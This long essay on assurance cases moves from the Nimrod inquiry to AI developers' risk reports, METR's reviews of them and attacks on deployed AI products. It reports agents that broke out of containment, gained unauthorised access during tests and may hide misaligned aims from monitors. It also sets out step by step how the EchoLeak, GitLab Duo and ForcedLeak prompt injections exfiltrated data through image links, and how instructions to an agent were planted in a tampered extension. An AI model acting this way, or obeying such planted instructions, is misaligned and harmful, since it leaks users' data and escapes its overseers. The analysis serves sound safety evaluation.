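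One of the nine methods rated an argument that engineers had dealt with all 21 hazards of a system. With good evidence throughout, support for the top claim was 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. Graydon and Holloway then supposed that the evidence for one hazard was almost worthless, and the score fell only to 0.77. When they relabelled nineteen of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, the score fell to 0.08. The score therefore depended far more on how the analyst counted the hazards than on whether the engineers had dealt with them all.

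Another method gave little weight to whether the list of hazards was complete. If confidence in the list's completeness fell from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence in the system's safety would fall only from 90% to 86%. A third method used a questionnaire that asked whether there was information on the engineers' competence, so two engineers with a long, documented record of incompetence would score well.

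Only two of the twelve methods came with any empirical test. One was an experiment with 31 master's students, who often gave noticeably different ratings when they assessed the same step twice. The other was a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that a method would make assessments more accurate, which shows that experts liked the method more than it shows that the method is accurate. Graydon and Holloway accept that a method that fails on extreme arguments may still work well on ordinary ones, but they want experiments to show it. They suggest checking whether different analysts get similar answers and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents.

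There is still a practical reason to put a number on confidence. The computer scientist John Rushby (2017) points out that DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs and only 26 for programs at a much less critical level. Regulators already accept less assurance where the risk is smaller, and it would help to know how much confidence they give up. According to a note on *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby also takes a more optimistic view of probabilistic methods than the one in the version of that report that NASA published.

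For now, arithmetic seems more useful for rejecting a case than for approving one. If the assistant's case misses its threshold even on the assumption that safeguards fail independently, the team can reject it without further analysis. If it meets the threshold, people still have to judge whether the assumptions are true.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe, a danger dating from the aircraft's design and modifications decades earlier. The Nimrod had a safety case, and the fire became the best-known example of a case that failed.

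In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the official inquiry, describes how the Nimrod safety case was produced. The Ministry of Defence outsourced it to the aircraft's manufacturer. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base helped to write it, and few there knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been properly dealt with. The work had taken nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to an extract from the inquiry's report in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books).

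The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. This is the same mistake as treating test attacks as a sample of future attacks. By 2006 the aircraft were older, harder to maintain and flying more than before, so the earlier flights were a poor guide to the later ones. Fuel had also leaked in the 1970s and 1980s, and people had come to regard the leaks as normal.

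The Haddon-Cave report, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, found that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter cases, written in-house with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. He also recommended renaming them "risk cases" to discourage authors from assuming safety, and warned that GSN diagrams can become self-fulfilling because they start from the goal of showing that a system is safe.

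Blaming this case and not the method is reasonable but incomplete. Lord Cullen's earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash heard similar complaints about railway safety cases. One witness said that auditors followed paper trails and rarely asked whether the case itself was adequate. If the same faults recur in different industries, the method at least makes them easy to commit.

### Confirmation bias and independent challenge

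The most prominent critic of the approach is the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Her central objection, in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), is that people whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Even careful, honest teams can fall into this confirmation bias. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) presents her objection alongside Haddon-Cave's. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that producing a case without this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

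The bias may also spread to the reviewer. In a 2014 exchange on the System Safety Mailing List, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's concern that regulators adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence when they should act as adversaries. Peter Ladkin asked in reply why the engineers who assess civil aircraft don't suffer badly from the same problem. But aircraft certification also relies on detailed rules, so aviation's good record doesn't show that reviewers of a free-form argument would do as well.

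Peter Wilkinson, who had helped to develop the British and Australian offshore regimes, accepts the point about bias. His remedy, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, is rigorous challenge by a competent regulator, which he thinks Leveson neglects. He also disputes Leveson's unsourced statement that offshore oil and other industries had much higher accident rates after adopting safety cases, and says that North Sea data don't support it. Those data begin in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case rules took effect, so they can't show whether accident rates rose from the period before.

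Challenge by an independent reviewer is probably the best available remedy, but the Nimrod case had an independent adviser. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* identifies it as the defence company QinetiQ. A reviewer needs the expertise and time to find faults, and the power to withhold approval.

Explicit defeaters are another remedy. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes combining them with counter-cases, which argue for the opposite conclusion. In the sales office, the company could pay someone outside the team to argue that the assistant will leak a contract within a year, because a team that writes its own defeaters may choose ones it already knows how to answer.

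### Whether assurance cases work

In *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"*, a study for NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017) examined case studies and interviewed experts about seven claimed benefits of assurance cases. *When Assurance Cases Are Needed For Security* (Winstead, 2025) lists the results, which are mostly favourable. The NASA study easily substantiated the claim that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, and found good support for the claim that they help with complex or novel technology. The researchers were less sure that assurance cases organise information better, because the rigour they often need makes them harder to read. Assurance cases might also offer an efficient route to certification, but only once an organisation has experience with them.

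The broadest of the seven claims was that assurance cases are "successful where suitable". According to the study, history and expert opinion support this claim well, but it is hard to test because anyone can say after a failure that an assurance case was unsuitable.

In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) note a more basic limit of the method, which is that the results come entirely from existing literature, little of it systematic, and from what practitioners said about their own work. They also observe that even if safety cases did no good, writing them would give engineers the impression that they were valuable. Engineers would therefore be likely to speak well of safety cases in interviews whether or not the cases prevent accidents.

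They do not conclude that safety cases fail. Major accidents are rare, companies keep their cases confidential, and few other safety activities have stronger evidence behind them. A useful study would compare safety cases with another use of the same money, such as following detailed rules, and trace how a case changes what engineers do. In one modest example, from a literature review that Wilkinson quotes, some offshore companies had never thought about their operations so rigorously until they prepared a safety case. That benefit comes from doing the work, so a company that buys a finished document may not get it.

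### The criticism of safety cases for advanced AI

AI researchers justify safety cases partly by pointing to older industries that use them. Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification holds only if AI developers also adopt those industries' methods. They criticize what they call alignment safety cases, the approach that leading AI developers and associated researchers have taken since 2024. They found that none of the examples they list had been formally peer-reviewed.

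Feakins et al. mainly object that these cases start too late, which is also an objection to relying on clean tests. If a developer ignores how it built a model, its case for release rests on having looked for dangerous behaviour and not found any. Feakins et al. trace this late start to an influential 2024 paper by Clymer and colleagues, which focuses on decisions about deployment. They also criticise a 2025 paper from AISI for implying that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems. The Nimrod inquiry supports them on this point, since it attributed the deeper causes of the fire to organisation and management.

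Feakins et al. are less convincing when they object to Clymer and colleagues' suggestion that reviewers read a "risk case" alongside the safety case. They argue that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence later rejected the idea. But whatever it is called, showing reviewers the opposing argument is a sensible response to confirmation bias.

Feakins et al. present their own case study in GSN. The top goal is that an advanced AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and the argument beneath it addresses two hazardous events. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. The other is a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, whereas the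 cyber template tests a finished model against a threshold.

For CBRN weapons, the reasoning starts with the training data, which contain relevant information and are too large for developers to remove all of it. Developers therefore train the model on human ratings of its answers, which reduces harmful answers but doesn't eliminate them. They then add deliberative alignment, the method that reduced the rate of scheming in OpenAI and Apollo's work. Finally, a named person decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

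This makes it easier to see who decided what, and when. It helps much less in judging how much confidence the case justifies. The evidence is published research on various models and methods, not results for one particular system, and the example does not estimate how much each step lowers the risk. The two training methods also act on the same model, so a prompt that gets past one may well get past the other. The remaining risk the owner accepts in the example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users, which is a side effect of the training and not the danger of weapons.

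Critics in 2025 doubted that safety cases are the right tool. Ryan Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, argued that they harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins et al. reply that a proper safety case largely involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development. Bowen and colleagues interpret British military standards as allowing developers to stop testing once they have a single compelling case. Feakins et al. call this a misreading, because the military keeps reassessing equipment until it is withdrawn. Both replies describe good practice, but the Nimrod's owners did not follow it, even though they operated under the same military system.

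The hardest problem for the approach of Feakins et al. is how to weigh a catastrophe. They acknowledge that the severity of human extinction appears infinite, so that even a negligible probability gives an infinite risk. They suggest relying on the principle "as low as reasonably practicable". But if the severity really is infinite, no finite effort to reduce the probability is ever grossly disproportionate. A developer who wants to release a model has to put some finite limit on either the harm or the effort, and engineering practice does not supply that limit.

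## Published cases for real models and what reviewers found

Since October 2025, Anthropic has published a series of documents in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of them. Together they show how assurance cases work for real models when the developer has a commercial interest in the conclusion and an outsider has read at least some of the evidence.

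A system card accompanies a model's release and reports the tests the developer ran on it. A risk report covers a developer's models as of a given date and uses test results and safeguards to support a conclusion about risk. Both are better evidence of what the developer measured and believed than of whether its conclusions are correct.

### Sound conclusions, weak arguments

Anthropic began with a practice run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). It concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's deployed models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Two other Anthropic researchers reviewed the report. METR (2025) also reviewed it, as an outside organization, saw redacted and unredacted drafts, and asked for further evidence. Both the report and METR's review went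 through several revisions as a result.

The first full edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) followed in February 2026. In one section, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from a model automating research and development (R&D) as very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. The case rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

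METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. By the formula for clean tests, even 15 unanimous answers would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 18% of similar staff disagreeing. Such a survey also measures staff beliefs about a model, and earlier METR research had found these beliefs to be poorly calibrated.

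METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted it because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a separate report on sabotage by Opus 4.6 and again agreed with the conclusion, but found several supporting claims weak.

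An assurance case is supposed to convince by its own argument, so a reviewer who accepts the conclusion for other reasons has in effect rejected the case. These reviews are therefore not approvals of the cases. This matters because the reviewers' other reasons may no longer hold for the next model.

### The August 2026 case on misalignment

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long and covers models as of 15 July. Its longest argument concerns misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic fears that a model with wide access inside an organisation could use it to tamper with systems or decisions and so make severe harm more likely later. It describes eight ways this could happen, such as quietly doing poor work on safety research, corrupting the training data of future models, and undermining decisions in a major government.

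Anthropic rated the risk as low, up from "very low" in February. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised the rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents. The rating covered Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model, known only as Model 2, that Anthropic did not plan to release. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes Model 2 as "heavily used" by staff to write software and generate training data. A model can therefore pose these risks without being released.

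The argument has eight numbered claims. Five of them divide misalignment by whether Anthropic has already seen it and how widely it shows up in a model's behaviour.

| Kind of misalignment | Why Anthropic expects little harm | Whether safeguards would limit the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Examples exist, but the expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very unlikely to exist (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
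| Unknown, severe and present only in some situations | Expected harm is low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

The evidence for Claim 3, for example, is that earlier models trained in similar ways did not turn out to be severely misaligned, and that when researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave, the results were easy to spot. Anthropic also considers it unlikely that its training process would produce such a fault without any sign during training, and its tests before deployment found none. For Claims 5 and 6, the case relies largely on monitoring and containment inside the company. Claim 7 is that the eight routes cover the danger well enough, and Claim 8 is that nobody is likely to have built misalignment in on purpose.

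Nearly all of this depends on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", Anthropic's term for a model's ability to undermine the oversight that is supposed to catch it. If the models lack this ability, not having seen severe misalignment is decent evidence that there isn't any. Otherwise, one would expect to see none even if the models were severely misaligned.

Claims that look separate can therefore fail together if Claim 1 is false. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 1% chance of severe hidden misalignment and a 30% chance that safeguards would then fail, for a combined risk of 0.3%. Now allow a 10% chance that Claim 1 is false, which would raise those two figures to 10% and 90%. That possibility alone contributes 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.9%, three times the original estimate. So most of the effort in checking the case should go into Claim 1.

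Anthropic lists four defeaters, or ways its assessment could be wrong: the models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes; their abilities or inclinations may change suddenly as they grow; they may recognise tests more often than it believes; and misalignment confined to certain situations may be more harmful and harder to find than it expects. Anthropic was also less sure of its argument from deliberately misaligned models after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The report includes a review by Claude. A model may well find errors in the reasoning, but its review is poor independent evidence on whether Claude models conceal things.

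The report's list of Anthropic's own lapses is some of its most useful evidence. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* picks out several. In one, agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. In another, training exposed the models' written reasoning to pressure from grading. The second lapse bears directly on Claim 1, because a model graded on its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that looks good but reveals less about what the model is doing.

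Anthropic also wrote its February report without knowing about a January incident involving an early version of Opus 4.6. On 30 July, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds the January incident as a fourth, from a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR.

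None of the four incidents was a catastrophe, and a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Anthropic had also told the models that they had no internet access, when a misconfiguration had given it to them. The fourth incident still weakens any argument that "we would have noticed", because Anthropic had the transcript for seven months and found it only because it was preparing to show its records to somebody else.

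### METR's verdict on the misalignment case

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment in October. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards or the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

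That last criticism is the most damaging. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a method gives the verdict "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. A reader who was 80% sure that the risk was low should be about 84% sure after reading the verdict. A long and careful document can therefore add little if its verdict would probably have been the same had the risk been high.

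Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of the report, and examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful public reader would have trusted the safeguards too much. METR still agreed with the overall rating because it based its agreement on the models' limited capabilities. If the models had been more capable, the same examples might have changed METR's conclusion.

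For the same reason, the October verdict goes out of date quickly. It applies to models as of July 2026, and Anthropic has since released more capable ones.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal report, without the underlying records. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR changed no conclusions during Anthropic's check. The veto is a weakness even though Anthropic didn't use it, because the public can't know how many critical reviews a company has blocked. Mowshowitz also notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, had not asked for an external review.

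### A threshold that Anthropic may have crossed

Unlike the misalignment section, the R&D section of the August report includes a numerical threshold. If AI progress becomes twice as fast as it was before AI sped it up, Anthropic treats this as an early warning that models might soon improve themselves faster than people can keep them safe. In the public version, Anthropic stated that it had not reached this threshold.

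*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. The public version gave the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

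Both versions could be literally accurate. A threshold turns an uncertain estimate into a yes or a no, and here the "no" left out what mattered most to a reader, how close the estimate was to the threshold. The cyber template discussed earlier calls for thresholds well below the level of real danger for this reason. Anthropic's threshold was an early warning, so crossing it would not in itself have meant a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

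For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had much wider access than for its October review, including the private report and extensive other data. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a sensible worry about research on speeding up AI, but the redactions mean that readers have to take METR's judgement on trust. METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

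### Chemical and biological weapons

Cases about misuse more often start from what a model can do. Anthropic uses a lower threshold for help with non-novel chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold.

Treating a model as dangerous requires less proof than declaring it safe. If Anthropic is wrong to treat Opus 5.5 as dangerous, the result is some unnecessary safeguards. But Anthropic can then no longer argue that the model is unable to help with non-novel weapons, so it has to show that the safeguards work. It can still argue inability for novel weapons, so the safety case for a single model can need a different argument for each type of weapon.

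Anthropic's earlier *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, concluded overall that the model did not advance beyond the company's most capable one. This shortcut saves a great deal of work, but any mistake in the assessment of the stronger model carries over to the new one. It also compares only what the models can do, and a weaker model with millions of users could create more risk than a stronger one with a few hundred if the safeguards are the same.

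Anthropic runs automatic filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon, and first deployed models with them in May 2025. In the August report, it disclosed that the filters had not covered conversations with contractors until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious disclosure in the report, ahead of the changed misalignment rating that most of the press led with.

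The 133 million figure is a count of unfiltered conversations and doesn't show how many contractors, if any, wanted a weapon. Contractors are also a narrower group than the public. But testing the filters would not have revealed the gap, because they may have worked perfectly wherever they ran. The missing sub-claim was that every route to the model passes through the filter. The email assistant's case needed the same claim about its outgoing messages.

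### OpenAI's case for a model anyone can download

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, so OpenAI could not base its case on them. It argued in the model card that gpt-oss-120b could not reach OpenAI's "High" capability level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even if an attacker retrained it for that purpose. For biology and chemistry, "High" means roughly that the model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, which is close to Anthropic's lower threshold.

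OpenAI tested this by training gpt-oss-120b further, as an attacker might, to make it as capable as possible in those fields. The model stayed below the threshold. OpenAI also compared it with other open models and found that it would add little to the biological capabilities already available. Outside experts, including METR, reviewed the method before release, and OpenAI acted on some of their recommendations. METR (2025) also lists gpt-oss-120b among the models whose capabilities it tested that year.

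OpenAI's argument is tighter than Anthropic's on misalignment. The claim is narrow, the threshold concerns something testers can measure, and the experiment directly addresses the most obvious defeater. This is partly because OpenAI asked what the model could do after heavy training, which is an easier question than how it would behave unwatched. But OpenAI's argument has a weakness that Anthropic's doesn't, because OpenAI cannot recall the weights. If somebody later finds a better way to train the model, reopening the case would achieve nothing.

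The table sets the developers' cases side by side.

| Case | Top claim | Threshold | Main defeater acknowledged | Outside reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, misalignment, August 2026 | Catastrophic risk is low | A verbal rating | Models may hide more than Anthropic believes | METR, from the internal report alone |
| Anthropic, automated R&D, August 2026 | AI has not yet doubled the pace of progress | A factor of 2 | The true factor may exceed 2 (private version only) | METR, with wide access and heavy redaction |
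| Anthropic, weapons, 2025–26 | Filters protect models that could help with non-novel weapons | Two levels of capability | Filters did not cover contractors for eleven months | Outside the scope of METR's two reviews |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | Retraining does not bring the model to "High" | "High" in OpenAI's own framework | Attackers may retrain the model | METR and others, on the method |

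The developers set all the thresholds in the table themselves. Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated R&D and novel weapons between its February and August reports. Such changes can be reasonable, since a threshold may turn out to measure the wrong thing. But to judge whether risk has risen, readers also need to see the new models measured against the old thresholds.

### One evaluator inside four companies

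Reviews of a single company's report cannot show how developers compare. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March and examined the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which agents operate within an AI company but beyond its control.

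The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and see non-public evidence about how they controlled their agents. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's announcement, each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control. METR states that the companies held back nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

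METR organised its findings by means, motive and opportunity. On means, it concluded that agents could already do substantial technical work unaided. In MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, they completed tasks that would take people weeks (METR, 2026). METR also set eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's own infrastructure, and considered what agents had notably not been reported to do.

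METR collected incidents and rated each on two scales: how far the agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended, and how deceptive it was. In some, agents broke out of the restricted environments meant to contain them. The incidents show that agents sometimes exceed limits they recognise. They don't establish that an agent wanted to escape its company's control, since an agent may break a rule simply to finish its task.

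The Frontier Risk Report is closer to an investigation than to a safety case. METR was not defending a company's top claim, so it had less reason to look only for reassuring evidence. The report's findings cover a single month, which ended four months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

### The auditors promised for the end of 2026

Unlike the regulators of nuclear plants and oil platforms, reviewers of AI models cannot stop the work, and developers have been reluctant to bind themselves. One of Nathan Calvin's criticisms of Anthropic in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is that the third version of its scaling policy dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Under the new policy, a finding like METR's that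 a report is far from adequate does not by itself oblige the company to act.

The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, could add some outside pressure. (The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general.) On 3 December, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

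The companies are to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, which is awkward. It is also unclear whether the standards will be public. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August the White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating the most advanced models. If it also kept the minimum standards private, outsiders would have no way to know what an auditor's approval meant.

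An audit of internal controls could be useful. A competent auditor might have asked in 2025 which conversations bypassed Anthropic's weapons filters, or whether the company's search for incidents covered every test with internet access. A company's records contain definite answers to those questions, but not to whether a model has learned to hide its aims. An auditor who signed off on a claim about that would make a guess look authoritative.

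Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, makes a broader version of this objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra therefore considers talk of auditing premature and thinks outsiders should investigate the way scientists do, by forming hypotheses, finding ways to test them and publishing as much of the evidence as they can.

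Cotra is probably right about misalignment and too pessimistic about the rest. Claims that a filter ran, or that AI has doubled the pace of research, are precise enough to check today. Publication still matters in both cases because it lets outsiders judge the evaluators as well as the companies. If the new auditors report only to the companies that pay them, the public will learn little more than that an audit took place.

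## Case reports: attacks on deployed AI products

Anthropic itself disclosed that its weapons filters had not covered contractors, but outsiders, either researchers or criminals, find the gaps in most deployed AI products. Each attack below crossed a trust boundary, the line between what a system's owner controls and what strangers can influence. The last column of the table gives a claim that an assurance case for the product would probably have contained. These claims are reconstructions and don't come from the vendors.

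| Incident | Trust boundary that failed | Harm | Claim it refutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, fixed in May 2025 | Between incoming email and the company's own files | Demonstrated | No outside email can make the assistant send out internal data |
| Amazon Q coding extension, July 2025 | Between strangers' code and the official release | A tampered release reached users, with no known damage | Releases contain only code that Amazon approved |
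| Imitation Postmark mail tool, September 2025 | Between the tool's author and its users' mail | Probably realized, number of victims unknown | Mail goes only to the recipients the user chose |
| McKinsey's Lilli, February 2026 | Between the public internet and the live database | Researchers got in, with no known misuse | Only authorised staff can read chats or change the assistant's instructions |
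| Companies that run models for others, July to November 2026 | Between a customer and each company that handles the prompt | Thieves used planted keys | Nobody stores or reads a prompt marked for no retention |

### Outside content read as instructions

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's email, files and chats. A search picks out passages that look relevant, and the model writes an answer from them, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Because the search covers incoming mail, a stranger can get text into the model's input by sending an email. Aim Labs, the research team of a security company, worked out how to steal data this way and told Microsoft in January 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft finished the fix in May, and Aim Labs published the attack, which it called EchoLeak, on 11 June.

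Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, describe an attack that got past several safeguards in turn:

1. The attacker emails an employee. The message contains instructions for the model, worded as if they were meant for the employee, and Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions lets it through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot an ordinary work question, and the search returns the email along with internal documents.
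3. The model follows the instructions and writes private information from those documents into a web address.
4. Copilot's filter should remove outside links from the answer, but it doesn't recognise the format of this one.
5. The address is for an image, so the employee's browser tries to load it without a click. The browser accepts images only from approved sites, but a Microsoft Teams service on one of those sites will fetch addresses from elsewhere. Through that service, the private information reaches the attacker's server.

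Researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click a link, though they do have to use Copilot.

Multiplying the safeguards' failure rates would have badly underestimated the risk in this design, because Aim Labs could look for a weakness in each safeguard separately and then combine the weaknesses in a single reusable attack. The last step is also an example of a defeater from the email assistant's case, that data leaves through a tool nobody listed, since few people would have thought of a Teams service as a way for Copilot to send data.

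Information Security Buzz reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. This also left them with no version number to record. In GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, the public entry for the flaw, the affected-version field contains only a dash. A company with an assurance case for Copilot would have learned in June that an important claim had been false for months, and it could not have compared the repaired product with the old one.

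The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports no evidence that anyone used the flaw maliciously. This is less reassuring if nobody could have recognised an attack in the logs, which is possible because the data would have left through one of Microsoft's own services.

Aim Labs presented EchoLeak as the first zero-click AI vulnerability, but the programmer Simon Willison, in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* (2025), calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He says the danger arises whenever a system combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". Checking for this combination is more useful for an assurance case than working from a list of known attacks, because a reviewer can spot it in a design before anyone has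 found an attack. The drawback is that many of the most useful assistants, including the sales office's email assistant, need all three.

GitLab's coding assistant, Duo, had a similar weakness. Researchers at Legit Security hid instructions in parts of a software project that outsiders can edit, such as the description of a proposed change. When a developer asked Duo about the change, it could copy private source code into the address of an image, which the developer's browser then loaded. Legit Security reported the weakness to GitLab in February 2025 and published its findings in May, after GitLab had stopped Duo's answers from loading such content from outside sites.

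ForcedLeak, which Noma Security reported to Salesforce in July 2025, started from a web form that companies use to collect enquiries from possible customers. Salesforce's Agentforce agents read these enquiries when an employee asks about them. Instructions hidden in an enquiry could make an agent send out customer records, again in the address of an image. Salesforce restricted which sites its pages could contact, but the registration of one approved domain had lapsed, and Noma bought the domain for about five dollars. Salesforce recovered the domain and in September began to enforce a list of trusted addresses for its agents. Like EchoLeak, both attacks are demonstrations with no known victims.

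*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) lists further examples. In 2024, a message planted in a public channel made Slack's assistant leak data from private ones. In 2025, a planted report of a software problem led a developer's assistant to publish data from a private GitHub repository. As with the doctored CV, these attacks worked because the model has no firm boundary between instructions and data. In the paper's own tests, an AI agent steered by a researcher got 296 of 363 models to reveal a secret from their system prompts at least once.

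GitLab and Salesforce both blocked the routes by which data could leave, so their repairs don't depend on the model ignoring the next planted instruction. Controlled replications are needed to determine whether current models still follow such instructions. A claim about exit routes is easier to support than a claim about which instructions a model will follow, because engineers can list the routes and close them. EchoLeak and ForcedLeak show that such lists can be wrong. Microsoft had approved a site without accounting for everything that ran on it, and Salesforce had approved a domain that somebody else could later buy.

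### Components that changed after approval

Amazon Q is a coding assistant that programmers install as an extension to their editing software. By July 2025 the extension had nearly a million installations. Its source code is public, and anyone may propose changes. The automatic process that built the extension held an access token with wider permissions than it needed. An intruder obtained the token and used it to add code to the project. Amazon then published the extension with the intruder's code as version 1.84.0 on 17 July.

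The added code was meant to start the Q agent on the user's computer and tell it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. According to Amazon's security bulletin, a syntax error stopped the code from running, and it changed nothing in any customer's systems. Amazon revoked the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. The intruder told the news site 404 Media that the aim was to expose Amazon's poor security.

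This incident caused little harm, but it refutes the claim that official releases contain only approved code. Developers could not cite an intruder's syntax error as a safeguard in an assurance case. The destructive part of the code was unusual because it was an English instruction to an agent that could already run commands. Software that scans for known malicious programs may not flag such an instruction.

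In September 2025, Koi Security exposed postmark-mcp, a malicious package that let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting tools to agents. Someone outside Postmark had published the package, copying the company's own open-source tool. Koi found that the first fifteen versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added a single line of code that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing message to an address the package's author controlled.

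Koi Security estimated that about 300 organisations were affected, assuming that one in five of roughly 1,500 weekly downloads led to active use. Since this share is a guess and some downloads come from automatic systems, the true number could be far lower. Any organisation that sent real mail through the bad version suffered a leak, so some harm probably occurred, though nobody has counted the victims. The author removed the package from the public library after the exposure, but this didn't remove it from computers that already had it.

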